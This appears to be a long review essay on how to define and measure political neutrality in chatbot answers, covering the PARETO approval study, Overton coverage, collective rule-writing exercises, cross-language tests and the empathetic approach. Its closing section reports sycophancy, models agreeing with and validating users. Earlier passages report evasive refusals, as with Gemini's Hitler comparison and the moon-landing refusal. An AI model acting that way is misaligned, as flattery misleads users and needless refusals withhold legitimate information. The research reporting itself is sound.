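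Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, scored answers by the share of viewpoints they cover. They recruited 1,208 Americans and gave each three questions from a set of 60. For each question, participants wrote down their own view, rated how well eight models' answers represented it, and voted on other participants' statements. The researchers grouped people who voted alike and treated each group as one viewpoint. An answer covers a viewpoint if that group's average rating is at least 4 out of 5.

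Poole-Dayan and colleagues found six viewpoints on gun control. If an answer covers only two of them, support for stricter laws (held by about 61% of participants) and a mixed position (about 5%), it scores two out of six, or 0.33. They also offer a version that weights each viewpoint by how many people hold it, which raises the score to about 0.66. Choosing between the two versions means deciding how much it matters to leave out a view that few people hold.

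The models scored 0.39 on average, or 0.48 with weighting. Pooling the best coverage from all eight models raised the score to only 0.69. In an illustration about carbon emissions, OpenAI's o4-mini represented only the majority who wanted regulation, while Llama 4 Maverick represented a minority more concerned about the economy. A user's choice of chatbot could therefore determine which of these views they read.

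A model could raise its coverage score by listing as many views as possible. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, therefore pairs coverage with "validity", the share of the views in an answer that people hold or regard as defensible. An answer that included the theory that extraterrestrials make crop circles might score well on coverage but poorly on validity.

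Inclusion and low perceived slant seem to be different qualities. Across the seven models and 15 questions shared with Westwood's study, Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that more inclusive models tended to look more slanted to readers (r = −0.41). With only seven models, a correlation of that size could easily be chance. But the pattern is plausible, because a bland centrist answer can seem fair while leaving out most of what people think.

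Coverage of viewpoints is also a poor test of how an answer ends. A summary of the carbon tax debate could represent all the main viewpoints and end with "demand action". It would lose points only if that ending made opponents feel the answer no longer represented them.

### Equal treatment of mirrored requests

Developers often compare how a model handles two requests that differ only in their politics. A tester might ask for one email urging neighbours to support a carbon tax and another urging them to oppose it. A model fails if it writes a rousing appeal for the tax but adds caveats to the appeal against it. *Clash of Languages* (2026) applies a rubric of this kind from Anthropic, the developer of Claude. A grading model compares the two answers for even-handedness and scores each for compliance and hedging, and the researchers calculate the gap between the sides. They found that a model's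 neutrality shifts with the language of the prompt, so a good result in English may not hold in other languages.

This standard works well when a user has asked for advocacy, because supporters and opponents should each get the call to action they wanted, at equal strength. It is much less useful when the user hasn't asked for advocacy. "Summarise the debate over a carbon tax" has no opposing request to compare it with, so a model could add "demand action" to that summary every time and still pass every paired test.

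### Maximum equal approval

In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Jonathan Stray (2025) of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley defines a neutral answer as the one that as many people as possible on each side of an issue would say fairly includes their perspective, with the same percentage approving on both sides. Stray suggests surveying people on each side to measure this. He rejects a ban on all persuasion because it would force a model to hide good arguments. He compares his definition to Wikipedia's "neutral point of view" policy, expressed in numbers.

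Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, made the definition precise. Let $s_1(x,y)$ and $s_2(x,y)$ be the approval that each side gives to answer $y$ when the user's prompt is $x$, on a scale from 0 to 1. The neutral answer is then

$$y^*_x = \arg\min_{y \in P(x)} |s_1(x,y) - s_2(x,y)|$$

Here $P(x)$ is the Pareto frontier, the set of answers that no other answer beats. One answer beats another if at least one side likes it better and neither likes it less. From this set, the rule picks the answer with the smallest gap between the sides.

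Suppose that a survey produced these invented scores for four ways of ending the carbon tax answer, where the last replaces the whole answer with a refusal:

| Ending | Supporters | Opponents | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Call your representative today and demand action" | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| "Tell your representative to keep energy affordable" | 0.35 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| A sentence on the trade-offs, with no recommendation | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.02 |
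| Refusal to discuss the tax | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.00 |

The refusal has the smallest gap between the two sides' scores, so it would be chosen if equality were the only criterion. But both sides prefer the balanced ending to the refusal, supporters by 0.66 to 0.40 and opponents by 0.64 to 0.40, so the refusal is eliminated. Both partisan endings remain, because each has the highest score from its own side. Of the three remaining endings, the balanced one has by far the smallest gap, so it is chosen.

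The result depends on which answers the researchers test. Without the balanced ending, no answer in the table scores higher than the refusal with both sides, so the refusal becomes the "neutral" answer. Strict equality can also rule out an answer that does much better with one side and only slightly worse with the other. A hypothetical fifth ending that scored 0.80 with supporters and 0.63 with opponents would gain 0.14 with supporters and lose 0.01 with opponents compared with the balanced ending, but the balanced ending would still rank higher under the rule.

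Stray and colleagues consider alternatives, such as measuring imbalance by the ratio of the two scores or choosing the answer whose lower score is highest. These would select the same answers in both cases here. In theory, the methods always give the same result if the frontier is continuous and includes answers that favour each side.

They defend the definition partly by asking what neutrality is for. Research on mediation suggests that its purpose is to keep the trust of both parties. They want people who disagree to share at least some sources of information, and they accept that other AI systems may be built for advocacy. This aim gives them a reason to reject a refusal to answer, because a refusal gives nobody any information. A test for slant does not provide that reason.

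### The PARETO study

To test the definition, Stray and colleagues built a dataset called PARETO. They chose 20 contested US issues, including abortion, gun control, deportation and a carbon tax, and wrote one standard survey question per issue to determine which side a participant was on. They then took 200 prompts from Reddit posts, 10 per issue, most of them lightly edited. For each issue, two prompts were neutral and the others leaned for or against the policy, mildly or strongly. One of the carbon tax prompts is "Wouldn't a pollution tax be the best option to mitigate climate change?"

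Each prompt received eight answers of around 150 words, for a total of 1,600 answers. Five of the eight were default answers, one each from Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4.1, Llama Maverick, GPT-5.4 and a preview version of Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5.4 also wrote one answer arguing for the policy, one arguing against it, and one balanced answer. The balanced answer began by acknowledging several perspectives, gave each side a short paragraph of equal length, and ended with the trade-offs and the room for reasonable disagreement. Its prompt included the instruction "Do not take a side."

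The researchers recruited 7,434 Americans through Prolific, a platform for paid survey participants. Each person gave their position on four issues, read one answer on each without knowing which model wrote it, and rated their agreement with seven statements about each answer, such as "I approve of this AI response" and "This AI response is fair." This produced 208,152 ratings. Approval runs from 0 for "strongly disagree" to 1 for "strongly agree", with 0.5 for "neither" and 0.75 for "agree", so a score of 0.68 falls between "neither" and "agree" and does not mean that 68% of people approved.

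The table gives the average approval across the 20 issues. The last two columns show how often an answer was on the frontier and how often it won under the maximum equal approval rule.

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | On the frontier | Won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 65% | 10% |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 35% | 15% |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 75% | 15% |
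| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 5% | 0% |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 50% | 0% |
| GPT, conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 85% | 0% |
| GPT, liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | 70% | 0% |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 85% | 60% |

The balanced answer won on 12 of the 20 issues. Compared with GPT's default, it gained 0.08 among conservatives and lost 0.03 among liberals. On average, Grok's default was almost as even as the balanced answer, but both sides liked it less, much as with the refusal in the invented example. It was also much less even on some individual issues. Liberals liked it more than conservatives did on abortion and universal basic income, while conservatives liked it more on deportation and taxing the wealthy. The other four defaults leaned liberal overall, though most defaults did better with conservatives on school vouchers and hate speech.

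On average, people rated answers that argued their own side about 0.75, and the balanced answer scored only slightly lower, by less than 10% on both sides. Agreement that the answer was fair fell by at most 2%. On some issues the drop in ratings was much larger, at 26% among conservatives on abortion and 14% among liberals on moving police funds to social services. Stray and colleagues attribute these drops to people who disapproved of including the other side at all. One participant wrote of a balanced answer on school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin".

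On every issue, at least one type of answer scored above 0.60 with both sides. The researchers call this high approval, which seems generous for a score closer to "neither agree nor disagree" than to "agree". On hate speech and school vouchers, the best answers reached 0.70 with both sides, while abortion and healthcare were among the hardest issues. Approval correlated strongly with trusting the AI and being willing to use it again, so it probably captures something developers care about.

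Answers to charged prompts got significantly lower approval than answers to neutral ones, and the drop was sharpest for the models' default answers. One possible reason is that participants saw the prompt above the answer, so a hostile question may have lowered their opinion of whatever followed. The answers themselves may also have been worse. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) gives some support to this second explanation, since it found that models cover fewer viewpoints once a user has revealed a belief.

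PARETO is the best evidence so far on what both sides will accept, but it did not test calls to action separately. The partisan and balanced answers differed throughout, so the study can't show how much of the difference in approval came from their last sentences. It also did not test a balanced answer with a partisan ending, like the carbon tax draft. Researchers could do this fairly cheaply by keeping the PARETO answers, changing only the last sentence, and asking new participants the same questions.

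Stray and colleagues used a language model to sort the written comments on strongly disliked answers by type of complaint. One type, "advocacy instead of neutral analysis", covers answers that recommend a policy when the reader expected a summary. It appeared in 24% of comments on disliked default answers and 22% of comments on disliked balanced answers, although the prompt for balanced answers had ruled out taking a side. Of the comments on disliked balanced answers, 45% complained of one-sidedness. People strongly disliked only 4% of balanced answers, so these comments reflect the views of a small and probably quite partisan group. They still suggest that no wording will look neutral to everyone, and that a developer should not treat every complaint about advocacy as proof of advocacy.

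### Approval and accuracy

People can approve of an answer that is wrong. Stray and colleagues acknowledge this objection, although their study covered only questions of value, asking whether people favour a carbon tax but not whether the climate is changing. But a summary of the carbon tax debate also needs facts. Suppose opponents of the tax approve less of a summary that says humans are warming the climate, and supporters don't much mind if that sentence is missing. A model trained for maximum equal approval would then learn to leave it out.

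Stray and colleagues expect partisanship to work against this. Each side should mark down misleading arguments from its opponents and weak arguments for its own position, so the best-scoring answer should contain the strongest fair case for both. They present this as a hypothesis for future research, and it seems plausible for errors that hurt one side, because that side has a motive to notice them. But neither side would mark down an error that both like, or one that both miss in a 150-word answer without sources.

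Putting neutrality ahead of everything else can go wrong, as Hall shows with an example from February 2024. A user asked Gemini whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had done more harm to society, and Gemini left it to each person to decide. Hall concludes that models should set out the trade-offs when evidence is mixed or values conflict, and say so when the evidence is overwhelming. Developers could build this into maximum equal approval by discarding inaccurate answers before comparing the rest. They would then have to decide which facts are settled, but on most subjects that is easier than deciding which policy is right.

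### Who counts as a side

Judging neutrality also requires deciding how to divide people into sides. PARETO divides them into two on every issue. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found six viewpoints on gun control using a question worded identically to PARETO's. An answer could please both of PARETO's sides on average and still leave several of the six groups feeling ignored.

PARETO does at least define the opposing sides separately for each issue. Most participants gave a mix of liberal and conservative answers to their four questions, and views on labour unions and the death penalty were only loosely related to the main left-right division. A test that compared only Democrats with Republicans would miss much of this variation.

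For future work, Stray and colleagues suggest using survey data to identify the sides. With a population of *n* people and room for *k* sides, existing clustering methods can guarantee that any group of at least *n*/*k* people with similar views is represented. This replaces a judgement about which views are reasonable with a count of how many people hold them. But the mixed position on gun control, with about 5% of participants, would be guaranteed a place only if the answer had room for 20 sides, which would leave about seven words for each side in a 150-word answer.

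The equal approval rule gives more weight to each member of the smaller side. If 80% of people support a policy and 20% oppose it, each opponent counts four times as much as each supporter. But a minority that isn't one of the sides has almost no influence. PARETO's question on transgender athletes divides the public by whether they think athletes should have to compete according to their sex at birth. Transgender people are a very small share of the public, so their approval hardly affects either side's average, even though the policy concerns them more than anyone else.

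Another common objection is that treating unequal parties equally preserves the inequality. Stray and colleagues reply that less powerful groups are often minorities, which the rule favours. They add that openly backing one side would drive the other away, and that people disagree about who has the power. The first reply works only for minorities that the researchers have recognised as a side. Stray and colleagues also accept that some positions, such as incitement to violence, should get no representation.

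The studies of slant, coverage and approval described here all surveyed Americans. PARETO's participants had an average age of 40 and were mostly women, and the researchers deliberately recruited slightly more conservatives than liberals. The formula could be used anywhere, but the scores and the list of open questions may not apply in other countries. For example, PARETO treats as contested whether the government should ensure that everyone has health cover. Britain's main parties all accept that it should, so a model that gave each side an equal paragraph there would present a broadly shared position as an open dispute.

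## The common-sense approach and whose common sense it is

Under the common-sense approach, a model answering a question about a disputed policy states what the opposing groups share, gives the relevant facts, and adds no call to action that goes further. This is a default, so the model will still write a rousing email against a carbon tax if a user asks for one.

Under this rule the carbon tax summary would lose "Call your representative today and demand action" and might end like this:

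> Burning fossil fuels is warming the climate, and a carbon tax would raise the price of fuel. Supporters and opponents both want families to be able to heat their homes, and neither wants worse floods and droughts. They disagree about whether the tax is worth its cost and who should pay.

A statement that nearly everyone agrees with can still slant an answer. "Nearly everyone wants families to be able to heat their homes" and "Nearly everyone wants fewer floods" are both true, but as the only closing sentence, the first helps opponents of the tax and the second helps supporters. The ending above therefore needs both. "Both sides want to cut emissions" would be worse, because some opponents see no need to cut them. Without a fair pair of statements, the summary can end after the last argument.

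### The argument and its premises

The case for the approach rests on three premises:

1. Opposing groups share some political positions widely enough for a model to state them plainly.
2. Presenting those positions as open questions misleads readers.
3. Urging action beyond them uses the model's reach to favour one side.

Surveys support the premise that shared positions exist, but agreement shrinks as the questions become more specific. Anthropic (2026) surveyed 51,993 Americans about AI and found that 71% wanted the government involved in developing and regulating it, including 79% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans. But when asked about eight specific areas, a majority wanted more than a minimal government role in only two, privacy and child safety. The common-sense rule also doesn't set a threshold, so it is unclear whether a position counts as shared when almost a third of Republicans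 did not endorse even the general statement.

*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a Google DeepMind experiment. AI agents represented simulated Americans in 1,000 discussions about rules for groups of AI systems acting together. Every discussion ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed on a text. Outcomes varied more when agents then had to divide a fixed budget among four priorities. Simulated people may be more agreeable than real ones, but it is plausible that people can endorse a general statement without giving anything up until it has to compete for money. Most statements that a model can safely affirm will be similarly general.

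The premise about misleading readers is strongest for facts and basic rights. A reader who gets "several viewpoints" on whether torture is wrong may conclude that informed people are divided on it. For other shared positions, a model can assert the position ("Elections should be counted honestly") or report the agreement ("Nearly everyone wants elections counted honestly"). Reporting agreement is accurate whenever the polls support it, even if the majority is wrong, but asserting the position requires a better reason than a poll. A developer could reserve assertions for positions with strong independent arguments, such as opposition to slavery, and have the model report agreement on the rest.

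Most readers of a newspaper columnist who writes "demand action" know her politics, but a chatbot may give the same ending to everyone who asks about the tax, including people who expected a neutral summary. If a million people read it and one in a thousand acted on it, legislators would receive a thousand extra calls, all on the same side. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) gives a related reason for being careful with public feedback on political content, which is that people judging one answer at a time may not consider "the possibility for scaled targeted political persuasion". The premise about reach depends on how many people a model reaches and whether they act on what it tells them. It is a weak objection to a campaign's own chatbot, which users know to be partisan.

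### Asking the public for shared positions

Developers have tried to find shared positions by surveying people, mostly about how a chatbot should behave rather than about policies such as a carbon tax. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, invited Americans in 2023 to help write rules for a chatbot. The 1,002 participants were a representative sample by age, gender, income and geography, except that the researchers screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants used Polis, an online deliberation platform, to vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on proposed rules, and could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements, which moderators cut to 275 by removing duplicates and nonsensical, offensive or irrelevant entries.

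Polis divided the participants into two opinion groups according to how they had voted. The researchers then scored each statement $s$ by its "group-aware consensus", which multiplies together the proportion of each group $g$ that agrees:

$$\text{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g \in G} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

Multiplying the proportions keeps a large group from outvoting a small one. Suppose Group A contains 90% of participants and 95% of its members agree with a statement, but only 40% of Group B do. Overall support is about 90%, but the score is 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38. The lowest-scoring statement in the final rules scored 0.723, which requires about 85% agreement in each group if both agree at the same rate.

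The researchers set that cut-off by taking the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, to match the number in Anthropic's own rules. They did not base it on a theory of what counts as shared. The score also depends on the number of groups. With five groups instead of two, 85% agreement in each would score only 0.44.

Participants agreed on a good deal, with a median score of 0.70. About half the concepts in their rules overlapped with Anthropic's, but the public put more emphasis on impartiality and accessibility. One of its rules was to provide "balanced and objective information that reflects all sides of a situation". Anthropic's post about the project, *Collective Constitutional AI*, lists two statements that failed because the groups disagreed. One put the common good above individual rights, and the other put personal responsibility and liberty above collective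 welfare. Disputes over a carbon tax are often about the same choice.

Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's rules and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public-rules model explained why scientists accept that it was real, while the other refused to answer. The public-rules model also tended to advise against legalising murder, while the other would not discuss it. But the public-rules model seems to have declined to give an opinion on political survey questions more often than the other did. This pattern comes close to the common-sense approach, although nobody designed the rules to produce it.

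The evidence for that pattern is fairly weak. Two of the researchers wrote the test prompts to bring out differences between the models. They inferred the extra refusals from a drop of two to three percentage points in how closely the model's survey answers matched those of every political group. The public's rules didn't remove the political lean either, since both models' answers resembled liberals' more than conservatives'.

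For an exercise in 2025, OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each person ranked four possible answers for each of 5 to 20 prompts. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, while disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how the ranking model interpreted the Spec, so the 80% may partly reflect that training. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI updated its guidelines on political content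 as a result of the exercise.

The participants also rated criteria for a good answer to each prompt, and could write their own. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published about 15,000 of these criteria, covering 986 prompts, in *CoVal*. One prompt asked whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. On average, participants wanted the model to present arguments for and against, and did not want it to take a one-sided stance. Other prompts produced conflicting criteria. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny, in which one man has several wives, in rural Senegal, participants favoured leaving out religious commentary unless the user asks for it, but also favoured including relevant Islamic context. The researchers made a shorter list for each prompt by keeping up to four highly rated criteria that didn't conflict. This kept the request for pros and cons on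 basic income but removed both criteria about religion on polygyny. The shorter lists look like common sense partly because the researchers removed the disagreement. The researchers say these lists often reflect the dominant views among participants, and an average of only about 17 people contributed to each prompt.

In a follow-up with 982 people and 140 of the prompts, the criteria matched the crowd's combined ranking on about 75% of comparisons, but predicted which of two answers an individual would prefer a little over 60% of the time. So even a good summary of a crowd's preferences is a rather poor guide to those of any one member.

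Anthis and colleagues tested a way to consult people more often, in which an AI agent interviews a person and then speaks for them in a discussion. In a study with 746 people, participants preferred this to giving their views to a single AI that wrote the policy alone, but most would rather have taken part themselves. In separate simulations, agents had more influence on the result when instructed to write longer messages or be less cooperative. A "shared" position reached this way could therefore partly reflect whose agent wrote the most or cooperated the least. The task was to divide an AI safety budget, so the study doesn't show how people would want a chatbot to discuss a carbon tax.

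Observers draw different conclusions from such exercises. Anthropic reported high consensus on most statements in its 2023 project. CivAI's *AI Opinions*, a demonstration that compares 20 models' answers to ethical and political questions, cites the two companies' surveys as evidence that people "disagree significantly on many important questions". Both readings are defensible, because people largely agree that a chatbot should be honest and balanced but disagree much more about what such a chatbot should say.

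### Objections to the approach

One objection is that common sense may just be the majority's opinion. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) describes a way of measuring common sense by how often someone agrees with most other people, which by definition makes anyone consistently in the minority deficient in it. It also cites audits of "common sense" tests for AI in which other people disagreed with up to a quarter of the answers marked correct.

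Requiring agreement across groups is a good reply, but like maximum equal approval, it protects only the groups the method identifies. A religious minority making up 2% of the population would have had about 20 members among Anthropic's 1,002 participants, probably spread across both opinion groups. And as *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out, the chosen principles govern the model even for users who rejected them. *Community Models* describes the Collective Intelligence Project's later work on letting communities define their own rules. That may suit a chatbot built for one community, but a general-purpose chatbot still needs a default for everyone.

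The objection weakens the case for the affirmations more than the case for the limit on calls to action. A member of a minority may reasonably resent a model that calls a view she rejects "common sense", but she loses much less when a model refrains from telling anyone to campaign for that view.

Common sense also changes. In 1958, 4% of Americans told Gallup that they approved of marriage between Black and white people, and by 2021 the figure was 94%. A chatbot in 1958 that affirmed the majority view would have endorsed a prejudice. Treating Black Americans as a separate group might have kept disapproval off the list of shared positions, but it would not have put support for interracial marriage on it. Repeating the surveys every few years would capture opinions that have already changed but would not reveal when a present-day consensus is wrong, so the approach needs some independent standard,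 such as basic rights.

Reformers similarly complain that the approach favours existing arrangements. Almost every reform starts as a minority position, so a model that affirms only shared positions will rarely affirm a reform. Defenders can answer that the rule also excludes "Tell your representative to keep energy affordable", and that campaigners can still ask the model for help with a speech or petition. This is a fair answer about calls to action, but it doesn't address summaries that list the drawbacks of a change and omit those of the present situation. The carbon tax summary should describe the damage expected from unchecked emissions as carefully as it describes higher fuel bills, and include the uncertainty in both estimates.

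Finally, the approach can sound cold to someone directly affected. Suppose a user writes that her brother is on death row and asks whether the state should abolish executions. "People disagree about the death penalty" is accurate but doesn't help her. The rule allows a kinder answer, since it limits only what the model affirms and urges. The model could acknowledge her distress, explain how clemency works in her state and tell her how to find a lawyer who handles such cases. But a model trained mainly to state shared positions and stop may well omit this help, and a developer would need to test for that separately.

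### Whether a model has one common sense

If a model applied the same standard of neutrality in every language, asking in Thai instead of English should make little difference. *Clash of Languages* tested this with 11 models, 16 languages and 14 topics, including climate change, gender and immigration. For each combination, the researchers requested ten passages supporting a position, ten opposing it and ten neutral ones, about 74,000 in total.

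The researchers converted each passage into a list of numbers representing its meaning. For each combination, they trained a simple classifier to distinguish the supporting passages from the opposing ones, then used it to place the neutral passages on a scale from −1 (opposing) to +1 (supporting). Their average position is the model's "neutral point" for that topic and language. Because the model wrote both sides, the researchers didn't have to decide where the political centre lies.

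They then calculated how much of the variation in these scores came from each source. The last column below follows from their finding that differences between languages, topics and models made up only 12% of all variation:

| Source of variation | Share of systematic variation | Approximate share of all variation |
|---|---|---|
| Language of the prompt | 62% | 7% |
| Topic | 26% | 3% |
| Choice of model | 12% | 1% |
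| Differences among the ten prompts for one combination | not included | 88% |

Language mattered about five times as much as the choice of model, but the wording of the request mattered far more than either. No language leaned consistently one way. The effect of language depended on the topic, and was largest for democracy and gender and smallest for renewable energy.

The 11 models shifted in similar ways. The average pattern of ten models predicted the eleventh's with a mean correlation of 0.61. This suggests that a model's version of neutrality depends more on the language than on the company that built the model. The researchers found no match beyond chance between the pattern and data on cultural values. Such differences might be welcome if they reflected what speakers of each language broadly share, but on this evidence, a Thai user gets a neutral point that differs somewhat from an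 English-speaking user's without being recognisably Thai.

Translation may account for part of the effect. Claude Opus 4.7 translated the prompts, and the researchers used only one translation per language. Swapping near-synonyms such as "about" and "regarding" within a language moved the neutral point by 0.16, compared with 0.28 for changing the language and 0.09 for changing the model. The method also leaves the cause of a shift ambiguous, because the neutral point can move if a model's arguments for one side are less forceful in Greek than in English, even when its neutral passages have the same content.

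In the study's even-handedness test, the grading model rated 14.5% of the pairs of supporting and opposing passages uneven, with the most uneven pairs on gender, immigration and climate change. In uneven pairs, the supporting side was treated better 11.5 times as often as the opposing side, and all 11 models favoured the supporting side overall. For climate change, the supporting side favoured environmental policies, so any of these models might write a weaker email for an opponent of a carbon tax than for a supporter. The researchers did not check these grades against human ratings. Two other grading models found fewer uneven pairs, but on the same topics and in the same direction.

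None of this measured how the neutral passages ended. A model might end its English summary with the trade-offs but add "demand action" in another language, and a developer who tests only in English would not find out.

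## The empathetic approach and the risk of taking sides

Under the empathetic approach, a model describes the concerns behind each position in terms that the people who hold it would accept. Whether the result is neutral depends on what the model does with those concerns. People use "empathy" to mean several things, and some of those meanings involve taking a side.

### Four things called empathy

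Suppose a user writes, "My daughter waited five weeks to see a doctor, and now they've put 200 illegal immigrants in the hotel down the road. Nobody asked us. What is going on with asylum housing?" This is a charged prompt, but it ends with a question that a model can answer. The reply could contain any of these sentences:

| What the reply does | Example |
|---|---|
| Recognises the feeling | "Five weeks is a long wait with a sick child, and you sound angry about it." |
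| Understands the reason | "You seem to feel that the town is taking people in when its clinic is already full, and that residents had no say." |
| Endorses the position | "You're right, the town has taken in too many people." |
| Urges action on it | "Write to your MP today and demand that the hotel closes." |

A campaigner for asylum seekers could agree that the first two sentences describe the user fairly, but she could not accept "You're right, the town has taken in too many people", which drops "you seem to feel" and states the user's judgement as the model's own. "Write to your MP today" then turns that judgement into a call to action, although the user had not asked the model to agree or to suggest any action.

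An empathetic reply can take sides more easily than the table suggests. "You're right to be angry" may mean only that the anger is understandable, but anger usually includes a belief that somebody has done wrong, and many readers will think the model agrees about who. Word choice can also imply agreement. A model that refers to "the illegal immigrants in the hotel" adopts the user's description of people who may be in the country lawfully while they wait for a decision. "Your voice matters, so make sure your MP hears it" sounds sympathetic and names no policy, but it is still an unrequested call to action.

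### The carbon tax ending

In this approach, the carbon tax summary might end as follows:

> Many supporters of the tax worry about leaving their children a more dangerous climate, and think it unfair that people can pollute without paying for the damage. Many opponents worry about heating their homes and getting to work if fuel costs more, and doubt that the government would return the money.

The empathetic ending explains why someone might care enough to support or oppose the tax, whereas the common-sense ending describes what both sides want. The empathetic ending also makes almost no claims in the model's own voice.

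The main weakness of the empathetic approach is that it can turn people into types. Some opponents of a carbon tax have no trouble paying their bills but think regulation or research would cut emissions better, or object to new taxes on principle. An ending that attributes only money worries to opponents makes them sound as if they have no argument. Writing that supporters "point out" and opponents "fear" can cause a similar problem, because it shows readers which side the writer takes seriously.

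### The ideological Turing test

A developer can check such descriptions with the ideological Turing test, which the economist Bryan Caplan proposed on Econlib (2011). In Alan Turing's original test, a computer passes if a judge cannot tell it from a human. To pass Caplan's version, a person has to state opposing views "as clearly and persuasively as their proponents". Caplan was answering Paul Krugman, who had said that liberals could explain conservative views but conservatives could not explain liberal ones. Caplan, a libertarian, offered to join five liberal social scientists in a chat room and answer liberal readers' questions for an hour, after which the readers would vote on who was the impostor. Krugman would do the same among libertarians.

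In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (2011), the law professor Ilya Somin reported that most people thought his attempt to argue like a liberal had failed. He partly blamed the set-up, since his readers already knew he was a libertarian. Chatbot users also know they aren't talking to a conservative or a liberal, so it is more useful to test whether people accept a model's description of their view. Anthropic uses the ideological Turing test in this sense, and wants Claude to describe each side's views in ways that side "would recognize and support".

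Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test*, measured how well people can imitate their opponents' reasons. They recruited 600 people from opposite sides of disputes in Britain over veganism, Covid-19 vaccination and Brexit. Each person wrote three reasons that someone on their own side might give and three that an opponent might give. Another 1,200 people then rated how far they agreed with the reasons, without knowing who had written them. An imitation passed if a rater who held the imitated view agreed with it at least as much as such raters agreed, on average, with reasons from their own side. About 54% of imitations passed on vaccination, 65% on Brexit and 71% on veganism.

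Ratings of imitations should be compared with ratings of genuine reasons. Only 32% of vegans' imitations of non-vegans passed a stricter test, which required a rating of "agree" or "strongly agree". But non-vegans were lukewarm even about reasons from other non-vegans, rating them 4.49 out of 7. Without this comparison, a developer testing a model's description of a similarly lukewarm group would wrongly blame the model for low ratings.

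The test has two gaps that matter for political answers. Before the rating stage, Brand and colleagues removed sarcastic and insulting remarks, changing "one of those idiots who thinks they will become magnetic" to "I think I will become magnetic". The pass rates therefore reflect the content of the reasons and provide little evidence about tone. The researchers also asked raters whether they agreed with a reason, and deliberately did not ask whether it was good or true, so a false claim about vaccines can pass if people who refuse vaccines believe it.

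Other experiments with people have had mixed results. In 1972, researchers had student "hawks" and "doves" on the Vietnam War write statements for both camps. According to Econlib, each camp rejected more of the statements its opponents had written for it. *Both Democrats and Republicans Can Pass the Ideological Turing Test* had Americans write 100 words on why they belonged to one party or the other, and found that each side could convincingly impersonate its opponents. The coverage scores of Poole-Dayan and colleagues are close to such a test for language models, because they are based on people's ratings of how well an answer represented their own view.

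### The case for making people feel understood

People may listen better to an opponent who has shown that they understand them. The best-known test of this idea with a language model is now a piece of history, because it used GPT-3. In October 2022, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse*, paired 1,574 Americans who disagreed about gun laws and had them chat online. In some pairs, one person received suggestions from the model before sending a message. Each time, it offered three rewordings:

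- one restated the partner's main point to show that the writer had understood it;
- one validated the partner's right to hold a different view, as in "I can see you care a lot about this issue";
- one made the message more polite.

The writer could send one of these, edit it or keep the original. Participants accepted a suggestion about two-thirds of the time.

Partners who received at least some reworded messages rated the conversation 4 percentage points higher than people in ordinary chats, on questions such as whether they felt heard and understood. Their willingness to respect opponents in general (democratic reciprocity) rose by 2.5 points, and by about 6 in chats that included all four suggestions. The people who received the suggestions did not rate the conversation higher, but they too became more willing to respect opponents. Views on gun laws changed no more than in ordinary chats.

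Argyle and colleagues showed that validation can do some good without endorsement, but the benefits were small and the researchers no longer detected them nearly three months later. The result also applies only loosely to a chatbot's own answers. When a partner who wanted stricter gun laws heard "I can see you care", it came from a person who disagreed and was making a concession by saying it. A chatbot can say the same thing to everybody without conceding anything.

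Nobody seems to have repeated the gun experiment directly with a newer model. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) still cites it as evidence that AI can improve how citizens talk without changing what they believe. It also cites a 2025 test on a participation platform, where a tool that recommended other people's comments raised participation and made discussions seem better. That tool didn't reword anything, so the test supports the general hope that AI can improve discussion more than it supports the gun experiment's particular finding. Message suggestions can also encourage division. In one condition of *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025), the researchers told GPT-4o to suggest messages reinforcing the participant's stance "even if it is divisive".

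Stating an opponent's view may also change the person who states it. In *The Ideological Turing Test for moderation of issue-based affective animosity*, Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025) had 203 people argue one side of a divisive issue. Those who argued against their own side felt less hostility over the issue afterwards, but their positions also shifted. Reading a model's fair description of the other side is much less work than arguing for it, and presumably has a weaker effect.

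### Warmth and flattery

The main objection to empathy is that a model may go from understanding users to agreeing with them. Researchers call the habit of agreeing with users sycophancy, and it often looks like kindness. *Am I the Asshole?* is a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. According to *Complacent, Not Sycophantic* (2026), human commenters there often point out the writer's fault, while GPT-4-class models tend to pass over it and stress empathy and validation. Users may not notice when a model is sycophantic. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports earlier findings that agreeable models made people's attitudes more extreme and certain, and that people trusted these models more and rated them less biased.

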